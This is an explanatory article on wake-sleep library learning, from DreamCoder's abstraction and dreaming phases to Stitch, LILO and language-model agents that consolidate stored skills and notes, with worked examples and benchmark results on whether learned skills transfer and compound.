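# Wake-sleep library learning for language-model agents, and whether learned skills compound

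## What are a learned library and a wake-sleep cycle?

In library learning, an AI system gets better at a kind of problem by building a library of reusable parts. It solves some problems, finds pieces that recur in its solutions, stores them under names, and uses them on later problems. Many such systems alternate between two phases. In the wake phase, the system tries to solve tasks with its current library. In the sleep phase, it stops taking new tasks and reworks its past solutions to improve the library or the way it searches for solutions. A wake phase followed by a sleep phase is one cycle.

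Researchers first applied the method to small programs. It is now also used in agents built on large language models, where the reusable parts can be code, mathematical lemmas or written instructions. These agents usually improve without changing the underlying model, so they can keep improving after its release. How much they can improve depends on whether the gains from one cycle help produce gains in the next.

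### From primitive operations to a library

A program is a series of instructions that a computer carries out. Every programming language has some built-in operations, called primitive operations, such as adding two numbers or changing capital letters to lowercase. Programmers must build everything else from these.

Suppose the secretary of a club wants to know how many different people signed up for an event through a web form. Some signed up twice, for example as "Ann@Example.com" and then as "ann@example.com" with a stray space. Before counting, the program removes any spaces in front of each address, removes any spaces behind it, and changes capitals to small letters. A week later, the secretary wants to compare the sign-ups with a list of payments to see who has paid. Both lists have the same inconsistencies, so they need the same three operations. A sensible programmer puts these into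 a helper function named `tidy` and from then on writes `tidy(address)`.

`tidy` is an abstraction, a reusable part that stands for a pattern found in several solutions. A system's library is the set of abstractions it has stored and can use in later tasks.

An abstraction is worth having when it makes the whole collection shorter. The pattern is three operations long and occurs in three places, once in the count and twice in the payment check. Writing it out each time takes nine operations. Using the helper takes six, three for the definition and one for each use. For a pattern of *m* operations that occurs in *n* places, the saving is *mn* − (*m* + *n*). If *n* is 1, the saving is −1, so a helper with only one use makes the collection one operation longer.

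The description length is the number of bits needed to write down the library plus all the solutions expressed with it. By this standard, a good library makes the total small. Under an efficient code, an item with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so an item that turns up half the time takes one bit and an item that turns up once in 1,024 times takes ten.

Shorter solutions are also easier to find. Suppose a machine searches for programs by trying sequences of 20 primitive operations. There are 64 million sequences of six operations. If three of the six operations in the right program form the `tidy` pattern, a machine that has `tidy` as a 21st operation needs a sequence of only four, and there are about 194,000 of those. But adding `tidy` slows the search when the right program is six operations long and doesn't use it, because the number of possible sequences rises from 64 million to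 about 86 million.

### Where an agent keeps what it learns

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a program that lets a language model, called its base model, run code, call other software, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent can keep what it learns in three places.

One place a language-model agent can store what it learns is its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Whatever the weights encode is available on every task, but they are awkward to change after release. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) point out that full retraining costs too much to repeat often, while a series of smaller updates tends to damage abilities the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

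The context is the text the model receives as input: the task, any instructions, and the record of the session so far. A model can learn a great deal from its context without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and its effects are lost when the session ends. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new ones.

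Library learning for agents mostly uses an external store, which is anything outside the model that outlasts the session, such as a folder of notes, a database or a file of code. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) describes an agent as a pair (Φ, K), where Φ is the base model and K is the library, which starts empty. For task *t*, the agent draws some abstractions from the library as it stood after task *t* − 1, and the base model writes a solution with those abstractions in its context. The agent then extracts new abstractions from that solution and updates the library. Only K changes from task to task, so it contains everything the agent has learned.

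A skill is an abstraction that an agent stores as instructions, code or both. A written skill has to pass through the context to have any effect. In that sense, an external library depends on in-context learning when it is used, and adds only persistence and selection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, nevertheless distinguishes memory from in-context learning. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's research, the company defines agent memory as what Claude keeps from experience between sessions. This definition excludes changes to the weights, learning within one conversation, and the summaries Claude writes to free up room in a long conversation.

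A store that only grows soon becomes hard to use. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), who built a memory system for agents at IBM, give a typical example in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* Many online services return long lists one page at a time. An agent that runs into this in five different tasks writes the lesson down five times. When it later looks up its most relevant notes, the copies crowd out other lessons. Consolidation remedies this by merging, generalising and pruning stored experience so that less material covers more cases.

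### Where the name comes from

*The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) introduced the first wake-sleep algorithm, which aimed to train a network to find the structure in data without being given correct answers. It had no library. The network has layers of units, each either on (1) or off (0), and two sets of connections. Recognition connections run upward and turn an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, into a pattern of activity in the hidden layers. Generative connections run downward and reconstruct each layer from the one above.

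In the wake phase, real data drive the network upward, and the algorithm adjusts the generative connections. For a unit *k* and a unit *j* in the layer below it, the change in the weight between them is

Δw = ε · s_k · (s_j − p_j)

where s_k and s_j are the states of the two units, p_j is the probability that the generative connections gave to *j* being on, and ε is a small constant. If *j* was on and the generative connections had made that look unlikely, the weight goes up.

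The sleep phase uses no real data. The generative connections run the network from the top down to produce an invented input, which the 1995 paper calls a fantasy. Because the network produced the fantasy itself, the hidden activity behind it is known exactly, so the algorithm can train the recognition connections to recover that activity. It uses the same rule that trained the generative connections on real data in the wake phase, with the roles of the two sets of connections swapped. The scheme is weak early in training, when the fantasies look little like the real data and the recognition connections are trained on the wrong examples.

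Hinton and colleagues imagined sending each input to a receiver as a hidden pattern plus any correction needed to reconstruct the input, and tried to minimise the number of bits sent. They trained a separate network on each of the ten digits, then assigned each new image to the network that described it in the fewest bits. The error rate was 4.8%, compared with 6.7% for a standard method that matches each image to its nearest known example.

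*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) applied the scheme to programs. One sleep phase grows a library, which the original scheme lacked, and the other still uses generated data, training a neural network partly on problems sampled from that library. Some later systems keep the library but drop the generated data. *DreamProver* (2026), a theorem-proving agent, cites both the original scheme and *DreamCoder*, but its sleep phase distils intermediate results from the agent's own proof attempts into general lemmas.

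People have since used the word even more loosely. Jayaram and colleagues place the 1995 algorithm, DreamCoder and two newer practices in a single line of "offline consolidation". The first of the newer practices is sleep-time compute, in which a model uses idle time between sessions to reorganise material it already has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens this to improving a policy from old data without new contact with the environment. The second is Anthropic's "dreaming", which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on in May. Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation describes a dream as a background job that reads a store of notes and up to 100 past session transcripts. The job then writes a new store, with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced, and leaves the original untouched. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of public notes on the product, mentions commenters on the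 forum Hacker News who objected that this amounts to writing notes to a file and loading them later.

They have a point about the name, because a dream of this kind generates no training data and changes no weights, so it shares almost nothing with the 1995 algorithm beyond its timing. It still counts as a sleep phase for library learning, because it reworks past experience into a better store. The comparison with the brain also matters little. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which trains a model to do this kind of consolidation, uses a theory of human memory as a design principle and explicitly makes no biological claim.

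Other current uses of "sleep" don't involve turning solved tasks into a library of reusable parts. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), sleep means extra passes over a stretch of text just before the model discards it. In *Learning to Forget* (2026), it means tidying the key-value cache, the working memory in which a model holds the text it has already processed. Behrouz and colleagues use a sleep phase to train a model's weights on data the model generated. This is closer to the original wake-sleep algorithm than most of the systems that build libraries, but it doesn't produce a library.

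| Work | What "sleep" works on | What it changes | Generated training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues | Inputs the network invents | Recognition weights | Yes |
| Ellis and colleagues | Past solutions and invented problems | Library and search network | Yes |
| *DreamProver* | Results from past proof attempts | Library of lemmas | No |
| Anthropic's Dreams | Notes and session transcripts | Stored notes | No |
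| Behrouz and colleagues | Recent knowledge and invented data | Model weights | Yes |
| *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* | Text about to leave the context | Fast-changing internal weights | No |
| *Learning to Forget* | The key-value cache | The cache | No |

### Storage, reuse, transfer and compounding

The claim that an agent "learns from experience" can mean four different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The club secretary's helper function can illustrate all four if we suppose that an agent now does the programming.

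Storage means only that the agent has saved something. A saved `tidy` doesn't help if the next job is to work out the cost of hiring a hall, which involves no addresses, or if the job does involve addresses but the agent never opens the file. Storage without benefit also occurs in practice. In *Agentics*, the pseudonymous developer theahura (2026) found that letting coding agents search transcripts of their past sessions brought no gain on software tasks when the agents had other sources of context. This is one practitioner's report, without published measurements, but theahura's company had built a product on the idea, and theahura had hoped to find a gain.

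Reuse means applying a stored abstraction to a task other than the one it came from, as when the agent calls `tidy` in the payment check. Reuse alone does not make the agent better, since it might have written the three operations correctly without `tidy`. Reuse can also do harm. If the club issues ticket codes in which "aB3" and "ab3" are different tickets, `tidy` will treat them as the same ticket.

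Jayaram and colleagues encountered this kind of failure on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. One of the agent's most frequently derived guidelines was to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5. It therefore mistook the first page, which held five items, for the last and failed a task that it had passed without the guideline.

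Transfer is a gain on new tasks caused by what the agent learned on earlier ones. To establish it, a researcher compares the agent with and without its library on held-out tasks, which played no part in building or choosing the library. Seeing the agent apply an old lesson, which is reuse, is not enough. In one of IBM's products, an assistant learned from one expense claim to convert an unsupported receipt before submitting it, and later did so with a different employee's receipt, taking 10 steps instead of 13. Jayaram and colleagues call this transfer, but under the stricter definition it shows reuse, because the two claims had different inputs and, as they acknowledge, the saving is not a controlled estimate.

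Their benchmark runs compare results with and without memory. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of 168 test tasks without memory and 89.3% with all 191 guidelines from its own earlier runs. That is a difference of 16 tasks, and they treat anything under about five as noise. GLM-5 scored 87.5% both with and without its 72 guidelines. The guidelines were in GLM-5's context, not just stored, but the score doesn't show whether the model ignored them or followed them without completing more tasks.

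Learning compounds when what the agent learned in earlier cycles helps it learn more in later ones, so that gains do not shrink from cycle to cycle. The DeepSeek result doesn't show whether this happens, because the agent built its guidelines from one set of runs and then took the test. Suppose the secretary's agent solves 50 of 100 held-out tasks with no library, then 60 after one cycle, 64 after two and 65 after three. Every cycle produced transfer, but the gains shrank from 10 tasks to 4 to 1. If learning compounded, `tidy` might let the agent match two lists of people for the first time. That solution would yield a helper called `match_people`, which would let the agent solve more tasks, such as finding members who have paid for years and never attended, and those solutions would yield even better helpers. The scores might then be 50, 53, 57 and 62.

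Steady gains alone would not prove that skills compound. An agent that meets a new kind of chore each month and learns one unrelated helper from each could solve three more tasks every month, even if no helper contributed to discovering another. One way to check is to delete the first month's helpers and run the second month again. If the agent learns just as much without them, its skills are accumulating but not compounding.

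## How does DreamCoder turn solved problems into building blocks?

DreamCoder learns to write programs from examples. In one task, it must find a program that turns the list [7 2 3] into [4 3 8] and [3 8] into [9 4]. Adding one to each number and then reversing the list works for both. DreamCoder starts with a set of primitive operations, called the base language, and usually 100 to 200 training tasks. It ends with a library of new functions and a neural network that predicts which of these functions a task will require.

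After six cycles, DreamCoder used its learned library to find a program that sorts a list of numbers with five function calls. The search took less than ten minutes. Written in the base language, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. DreamCoder had first learned `filter`, which keeps the items in a list that meet some condition. It used `filter` to build a function that finds the largest number in a list, and used that function to build one that finds the *n*th largest. Sorting then only requires taking the largest number, the second largest, and so on.

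DreamCoder has a wake phase and two sleep phases, called abstraction and dreaming. It builds on an earlier system, EC2, which *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (Ellis, Morales and colleagues, 2018) described as a loop of exploring, compressing and compiling. DreamCoder keeps that loop but changes how it finds shared parts and trains the network.

### The wake phase

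In each wake phase, DreamCoder draws a random batch of training tasks. For each task, the network takes the examples as input and assigns probabilities to the functions in the library. DreamCoder then generates complete programs, starting with the most probable, and runs each one on the examples. It searches until it reaches a time limit and keeps up to five programs that give the right outputs.

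The search considers only programs whose parts have compatible types, so it never tries to add a number to a letter. Otherwise it is plain enumeration. Ellis and colleagues chose such a simple method for EC2 to show that a good library and a good network can make even simple search practical.

A program can pass every example by storing the answers, such as [4 3 8] and [9 4], and returning the one that matches the input, but it would fail on any other list. DreamCoder has no rule against such programs, but it favors programs that are short in its current language, and storing answers makes a program longer.

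### What the system maximises

That preference is part of a single objective, which DreamCoder's phases take turns to improve. Let *x* be a task, ρ a program and *L* the library. Let θ be a set of weights that says how likely a program is to use each item in the library. In the notation of Ellis and colleagues, slightly simplified, the objective is

J(L, θ) = P[L, θ] · ∏ₓ Σ_ρ P[x | ρ] · P[ρ | L, θ]

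P[x | ρ] measures how well a program ρ fits a task x. For tasks with fixed inputs and outputs, it is 1 if the program gets every example right and 0 otherwise. Other tasks require a program that generates random but plausible text, such as phone numbers. For these, P[x | ρ] is the probability that the program would generate the examples.

P[ρ | L, θ], the factor that counts against stored answers, is the probability of the program before anyone looks at the task. It is roughly the product of the probabilities of the program's parts. In a language of ten equally likely symbols, a five-symbol program has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a six-symbol program 1 in a million.

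The formula sums over ρ because a task can have many correct programs, and takes a product over *x* because one library has to serve all the tasks. The remaining factor, P[L, θ], shrinks exponentially as the total size of the library's functions grows, which makes large libraries improbable. Without it, DreamCoder could turn every solution into its own library function. Each program would then be one symbol long, and the system would have learned nothing it could reuse on other tasks.

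DreamCoder can't sum over infinitely many programs, so it sums over only the ones it has saved for each task. The result is a lower bound on the full sum. The wake phase raises this bound by finding better programs for a fixed library, and the abstraction phase raises it by finding a better library for fixed solutions. The dreaming phase trains the network without changing the library, so that the next wake phase finds good programs sooner.

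If we count only the best program for each task and take the negative logarithm, the product becomes a sum of bits:

−log₂ P[L] − Σₓ log₂ (P[x | ρₓ] · P[ρₓ | L])

This is the total description length. The first term is the length of the library and the second is the length of the solutions, so the most probable library is the one that makes the total shortest.

### When a new function pays for itself

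Suppose a language has 10 equally likely symbols. Each symbol takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits to encode, so a fragment of four symbols takes 13.3 bits. If five programs each contain the fragment once, encoding all five copies takes about 66 bits.

DreamCoder can instead define the fragment once, as a function. The definition takes 13.3 bits. The language now has 11 symbols, so each call takes log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, and five calls take 17.3 bits. The total is about 31 bits, 36 fewer than writing the fragment out five times. If the fragment were used only once, defining and calling the function would take 16.7 bits, compared with 13.3 for writing the fragment out.

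The new function also lengthens the encoding of every other symbol by about 0.14 bits, because each symbol must be distinguished from one more option. If the programs contain 100 other symbols, this adds 14 bits and reduces the net saving from 36 bits to 22. At about 260 other symbols, the saving is gone.

The weights θ reduce this effect because they let DreamCoder treat some symbols as more likely than others. If it gives the new function a probability of 1%, each call takes 6.6 bits, but every other symbol takes only about 0.014 bits more than before. With 260 other symbols, the function would still save about 16 bits. DreamCoder also adds a small fixed penalty for each additional weight, which discourages functions that save few bits overall.

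### The abstraction phase

The fragment often looks different from one program to another, although the calculation above assumes it looks the same in all five. Here are two programs that DreamCoder might find in the wake phase, rewritten in more readable notation. The first doubles every number in a list, and the second subtracts one from every number.

```
f(list) = if empty(list) then []
          else join(first(list) + first(list), f(rest(list)))

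g(list) = if empty(list) then []
          else join(first(list) - 1, g(rest(list)))
```

Both programs apply an operation to every item of a list, but the operations differ. Because the operation sits in the middle of the shared code, a system that copies out repeated pieces will find only fragments of that code. Rewriting each program to take the operation as an argument makes the remaining code identical. That code is the standard function `map`, which applies any given operation to each item of a list. With `map` in the library, both programs shrink to a few symbols.

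DreamCoder finds such rewrites by running evaluation backwards. To evaluate `double(5)`, where `double(x)` means `x + x`, a computer substitutes 5 for `x` and gets `5 + 5`. DreamCoder instead starts from `5 + 5` and works out which functions and arguments could have produced it. The function might have been `x + x`, `x + 5` or `5 + x`, with 5 as the argument. By default, DreamCoder takes up to three backward steps. In the `map` example, that gives about 10¹⁴ possible rewrites, which would take centuries to list.

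DreamCoder stores the possible rewrites of a program in a graph that records the alternatives at each point, without writing out every combination. Two alternatives at each of 20 points need only 40 entries but describe about a million programs. A graph with a million nodes, which takes minutes to compute, covers all 10¹⁴ rewrites.

The graph also records which pieces of code are equivalent, so rewrites found separately can be combined. In `(1 + 1) * (5 + 5)`, one backward step turns `1 + 1` into `double(1)`, and another turns `5 + 5` into `double(5)`. The graph then yields `double(1) * double(5)`, even though DreamCoder never searched for the two changes together.

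DreamCoder scores candidate functions by how much each would improve the objective, again allowing for all the rewrites in the graph. It adds the best one to the library and repeats until no candidate helps. New functions can call old ones, so the library grows in layers.

EC2 did no such rewriting. It looked for fragments that matched apart from a few gaps, which works when solutions already look alike. For example, given one program that changes full stops to hyphens and another that changes hyphens to commas, it could extract a general function for replacing one character with another.

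Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with EC2 on 20 introductory programming tasks. Both systems started with little more than the operations of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks with a library of 11 functions, including `map`. EC2 built 14 less general functions and could not solve the harder tasks that combine two lists item by item.

### Why a larger library needs a better guide

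Like `tidy`, any new function shortens the search for some programs and lengthens it for others. *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth, 2023) describes this as a trade-off between the search's depth (the number of steps in the program) and its breadth (the number of options at each step). The number of candidates is roughly the breadth raised to the power of the depth.

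Suppose the right program has 12 steps and the language has 10 primitives. Blind search then has 10¹² candidates to cover. If we add five functions that each replace three steps, and the whole program can be written with them, it shrinks to four steps with 15 options each. That gives 15⁴ candidates, or about 51,000, which is roughly 20 million times fewer.

If none of the five functions applies, the program still has 12 steps, but the number of candidates rises to 15¹², about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, so the library makes the search 130 times longer. If one function applies once, the program has ten steps and the search covers about 5.8 × 10¹¹ candidates, a little over half the original number.

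The network reduces the breadth of the search. If it could rule out all but five of the 15 options at each step, finding the four-step program would take at most 625 candidates. Finding the 12-step program, which uses none of the new functions, would take about 240 million, far fewer than the 10¹² for blind search without a library. With a good network, adding a function to the library therefore slows the search much less on tasks that don't need it.

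### The dreaming phase

A neural network can't learn much from 100 or 200 tasks, so DreamCoder makes up more. It assembles programs from its library and runs them on inputs taken from the real tasks. The inputs and outputs form a new task, called a fantasy, and the program is a known solution. DreamCoder trains the network on an equal mix of fantasies and replays of real tasks that it solved in the wake phase. The replays keep the training relevant to the real tasks, and DreamCoder can generate as many fantasies as it needs.

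The fantasies improve as the library improves. In one domain, DreamCoder writes programs that move a pen to draw pictures. Before learning, its invented drawings were mostly single line segments. After 20 cycles, they were elaborate figures that combined shapes from the library in ways that never occurred in the training tasks.

DreamCoder looks for the most probable program that solves each fantasy task and trains the network to predict it, whereas the original wake-sleep algorithm would train the network to recover the exact program that generated the task. This matters because many programs do the same thing. For example, *x* + 0 is the same as *x*, and (1 + 1) + 1 is the same as 1 + (1 + 1). If the network spreads probability over all the versions, the search repeatedly tries equivalent programs.

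The network can settle on one version only if its predictions depend on context. EC2's network gave each function a single probability for the whole task, whereas DreamCoder's gives each function a probability in each position, depending on which function will receive the result. It can then exclude zero from additions and still allow it elsewhere. The network runs only once per task and produces a table of these probabilities, so it doesn't slow down the search.

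Ellis and colleagues tested both changes by training networks on simple sums and then sampling programs from them. Compared with EC2's approach, the two changes together cut the share of samples that added zero to something from 37.4% to 2.5%, and raised the share that grouped their additions to the right from 63.0% to 97.9%. With the new training target but EC2's context-free probabilities, the network stopped adding zero only because it stopped using zero at all.

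### Results in eight domains

Ellis and colleagues tried DreamCoder on eight kinds of problem. For six, they tested it on held-out tasks. For the other two, they measured how many training tasks it solved, which shows what it can discover but not whether the library transfers to new tasks.

| Domain | What the program has to do | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List processing | Transform lists of numbers | 109 | 78 |
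| Text editing | Reformat text, for example turn names into initials | 128 | 108 |
| LOGO graphics | Draw a given picture with a pen | 80 | 80 |
| Block towers | Build a given tower with a simulated hand | 54 | 53 |
| Text patterns | Generate more text like five examples | 128 | 128 |
| Symbolic regression | Find the formula behind a curve | 100 | 100 |
| Physical laws | Find equations that fit numerical data | 60 | none |
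| Recursive programming | Solve introductory exercises from a minimal base language | 20 | none |

The text-editing tasks came from a 2017 programming competition. Before any learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of them, or four tasks, within ten minutes each. After learning, it solved 79.6%, and the average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. When given the competition's full allowance of an hour and eight processors per task, it solved 84.3%, about the same as the best competitor's 82.4%, since the difference is only two tasks. But the competition supplied a separate set of hand-picked operations for each problem, while DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

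In LOGO graphics and block towers, DreamCoder solved nearly all the held-out tasks. Without the library or without the network, it never solved more than 60% of them. Across the six domains, it did at least as well as every alternative, including a version that stored whole solutions as functions instead of looking for shared parts.

In one text-pattern example, the full system inferred the pattern of brackets, digits and hyphen from five American phone numbers and generated new numbers such as (099) 242-2029. Without library learning, the system's pattern allowed any character where the opening bracket and the hyphen should be, so one of the strings it generated began "?773)".

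For EC2, Ellis and colleagues published exact figures with each part removed. These are the shares of held-out tasks that each version solved:

| Version of EC2 | List processing | Text editing | Symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned library and network | 94% | 74% | 84% |
| Learned library only | 79% | 43% | 75% |
| Network only | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| Neither | 37% | 4% | 37% |

The library accounts for most of the gain in list processing and symbolic regression. In those two domains, a network without a learned library did about as well as blind search, probably because random programs in a bare language make poor training material, as DreamCoder's early drawings suggest. With a library, the network added 15 and 9 percentage points, respectively. In text editing, the network added about 30 points with or without the library.

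On the physics tasks, DreamCoder's library grew from general operations to concepts specific to physics. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and functions such as `map`, and received data generated by 60 laws and identities from exam revision sheets. It first built vector operations, such as sums and lengths. From those it built a template for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force. After eight cycles, its best run had solved 93.3% of the tasks. The average over five runs was 84.3%, only slightly above EC2's average of 81.1% over three runs, so DreamCoder's better refactoring and training made little difference here.

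### Do deeper libraries solve more?

The sorting program depended on a chain of functions, each of which used the one before. Ellis and colleagues looked for the same pattern across domains by measuring each library's depth, the number of layers of functions built on one another. Depth correlated strongly with the share of tasks solved (*r* = 0.79), while the number of functions mattered less. Libraries also grew deeper with the network, and at any given depth the system solved more tasks with it than without it.

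The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each data point is one cycle of one run, and later cycles have both deeper libraries and more solved tasks, so the two could rise together even if depth contributed nothing. The sorting example is better evidence, although it is a single case, because the estimate of 10⁷² years implies that DreamCoder could not have found the program without the functions it had learned earlier.

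Palmarini and colleagues reran DreamCoder on the six domains with held-out tasks, for ten cycles and with three random starting points. They used the original code, mostly with smaller batches and shorter time limits, and also tested a different way of choosing functions. DreamCoder chooses functions based on solutions it has already found, so it may overlook one that would help mainly with unsolved tasks, but the network has also learned from fantasies and makes predictions about unsolved tasks too.

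Their method therefore asks how much of the network's difficulty a function would remove. For a function *f* that occurs *n* times in a program ρ, the score is

n · log q(f) / log q(ρ)

where *q* is the probability that the network gives to each. If a program costs the network 40 bits and the fragment accounts for 13.3 of them, the score is about one third. The method then favours functions that the network expects to use and that have high scores in the programs it prefers. If the network has no preferences at all, the method reduces to something close to ordinary compression, in which large fragments with many uses win.

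With the rest of the system unchanged, the new method did better in every domain except text editing, where the results were similar. The gap was largest in the middle cycles, reaching 13% in list processing and more than 17% in the other domains, and narrowed later, once there were more solutions to learn from. So compression is a weaker guide when the system has solved few tasks. People may not rely on compressing past solutions either. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) tests whether they choose helpers to shorten future tasks.

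### Computing cost and limits

DreamCoder usually needs about a day on 20 to 100 processors to learn a domain. In list processing and text editing, it used a sixth of the computation that EC2 did. EC2 tried every task in every cycle, and ran three cycles with two hours per task on 128 processors. DreamCoder tried a random batch of tasks in each cycle, which allowed it to run ten cycles with 12 minutes per task on 64 processors. Once trained, it found its solutions in a median search time of 15 seconds.

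Refactoring takes more computation as programs get longer and more numerous. The graph keeps this manageable for longer programs, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of backward steps. Comparing every candidate function with every program was also too slow in practice, so DreamCoder examines only the most promising candidates. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamCoder could not handle collections of a few hundred programs averaging 76 symbols or more, and introduced a replacement called Stitch that is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

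A more basic limit is that DreamCoder can only compress solutions it has already found, so its base language has to make at least some tasks solvable in the first cycle. The training tasks also have to range from easy to hard within one subject. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a collection with easy tasks about lists and hard tasks about graphs (networks of connected points), where the functions learned from the lists would not help with the graphs.

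People still do much of the work before learning starts. For list processing, Ellis and colleagues supplied arithmetic, a test for prime numbers, and general functions for working through a list, such as `map`. When they withheld the list functions and started from the Lisp operations, DreamCoder rediscovered `map`, but it took five days on 64 processors, close to a year of processor time, to solve 20 beginners' exercises. This run didn't use the network, because 20 tasks were too few to make it useful.

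Harder tasks make the starting language more important. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) adapted DreamCoder to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the task is to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. An earlier attempt had given DreamCoder five grid operations and 36 of the easier puzzles. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee wrote a language with 81 operations because they expected the puzzles to be too hard for the abstraction phase to discover such operations by itself. They based most of the operations at least loosely on an existing hand-written solver.

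Their version solved three times as many puzzles as the earlier attempt, and with the network it tried about a tenth as many programs before finding a solution. At first the network learned nothing useful from dreaming, because the invented programs were so complicated that even a person could not have solved the resulting puzzles. It began to learn once they limited the programs to a depth of three operations. The system still solved fewer puzzles than the best hand-written solver of the time.

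Every domain in the original experiments also had clear rules and an automatic check for correct answers. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that most real data are messier. Because learning everything from a minimal language takes so much computation, they suggested starting from much richer material, such as the standard libraries of modern programming languages, and letting the system build specialised functions on top.

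## How do language models run the same loop?

DreamCoder needed days to rediscover `map` from a minimal language because it started without any training on other people's programs. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of code, so it can usually write `map` on the first attempt. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to replace different parts of DreamCoder. Some systems use the model mainly to propose solutions, while others also use it to find reusable parts or judge whether a solution works. Most drop DreamCoder's dreaming phase. They have less need for invented practice problems because the language model is already trained and its context can steer it towards the right functions.

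### A language model joins the search

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) keeps DreamCoder's loop but adds a language model to the wake phase and a documentation step to the sleep phase. Each task comes with examples and a short description in English. One task is to replace every vowel in a word with an "s".

LILO prompts Codex, an early OpenAI code model, with the functions in the library, some earlier tasks with their solutions, and the description of the new task. Codex writes up to 16 programs per task, and LILO runs them and keeps any that give the right outputs. An enumerative search like DreamCoder's then looks for solutions as well.

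Codex can list the five vowels because the word "vowel" appears many times in its training data, while enumeration would have to find them among 26⁵, or nearly 12 million, combinations of letters. Enumeration does better when a description contains little information about the program. For example, the word "snowflake" doesn't specify how to build one in this particular drawing language.

In the sleep phase, LILO passes all the solutions to Stitch, the fast replacement for DreamCoder's abstraction phase. The language model then names and describes the functions Stitch finds, and the next cycle starts with the new library.

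### How Stitch finds shared code

Stitch skips DreamCoder's step of rewriting old programs and builds the shared function directly. Bowers and colleagues explain the method with three small programs, shown here in ordinary notation. The second program runs on every number *x* in a list.

```
3 + (2 + 4) * 2
3 + 4 * (3 + x)
2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))
```

All three contain the pattern `3 + a * b`. Stitch finds it by starting with a hole, written `?`, and filling it in one piece at a time. Each piece can rule out places that the pattern matched before, but it can't add new ones. For example, `3 + ?` matches four places, one in each program plus the `3 + x` inside the second. Filling the hole with a multiplication gives `3 + ? * ?`, which matches only three, because `3 + x` contains no multiplication.

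Stitch uses this fact to avoid most of the search. A function's value is roughly the number of symbols it captures times the number of places it fits. `3 + a * b` captures three symbols (the 3, the plus and the times) in three places, so it scores 9. Functions that begin `2 + ?` can fit only `2 + 4` and `2 + 1`, which have three symbols each, so none can score more than 6. Stitch therefore discards the whole group without examining it. Stitch's exact score also accounts for the length of the definition and the calls, but the same reasoning applies, and the search still finds the highest-scoring function.

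Stitch then rewrites all the programs with the new function and searches again, so later functions can call earlier ones. It uses about a hundredth of the memory that DreamCoder's method needs, but it compares programs as written, so it can miss a pattern that appears only after rewriting. Bowers and colleagues show that the two methods can work together.

In LILO, Stitch usually finishes within seconds on one processor, so LILO can rebuild its entire library from the base language in every cycle. This means a function that looked useful early on can drop out later.

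### What the names and the library contributed

Stitch gives its functions names such as `fn_42`. These names don't affect an enumerative search, but a language model infers what code does partly from the words in it. When Grand and colleagues gave the model a library of functions without descriptive names, it solved fewer tasks than with no library.

They therefore added a step called AutoDoc, in which a language model is given each function with examples of its use and writes a name and description for it. The function that lists the vowels was named `vowel_regex`. Later requests to the model include the earlier names, so a function that uses `vowel_regex` could be named `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

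These are the average share of held-out tasks each version solved over three runs. In the scene questions, the program answers a question about a picture of simple objects or edits the scene. The version of DreamCoder in this comparison also used the English descriptions and Stitch.

| Version | Text editing | Scene questions | LOGO graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
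| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model and enumeration, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Language model, unnamed library | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Language model, documented library | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Full LILO | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

Documentation recovered about 10 points in text editing and 2 in scene questions, but nothing in graphics. Some of the graphics descriptions were wrong or unhelpful. AutoDoc named two polygon functions after how they move the pen, not the shape they draw, and described a constant length as doubling. AutoDoc uses each description when writing the next, so such mistakes can spread.

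Even when the library was documented, the language model on its own did no better with it than without it. Full LILO beat the version with both kinds of search and no library, but by less than a point in two domains. Its 11-point lead in graphics is uncertain because its results there had a standard deviation of 22 points.

The library was much more useful to the enumerative search. Grand and colleagues froze each final library and ran the search without a language model or descriptions. With only the base language, the search solved 22.0% of the text tasks, 29.1% of the scene questions and 0.9% of the graphics tasks. With LILO's libraries, it solved 64.3%, 92.6% and 41.1%, and with DreamCoder's, it solved 41.6%, 91.6% and 30.6%.

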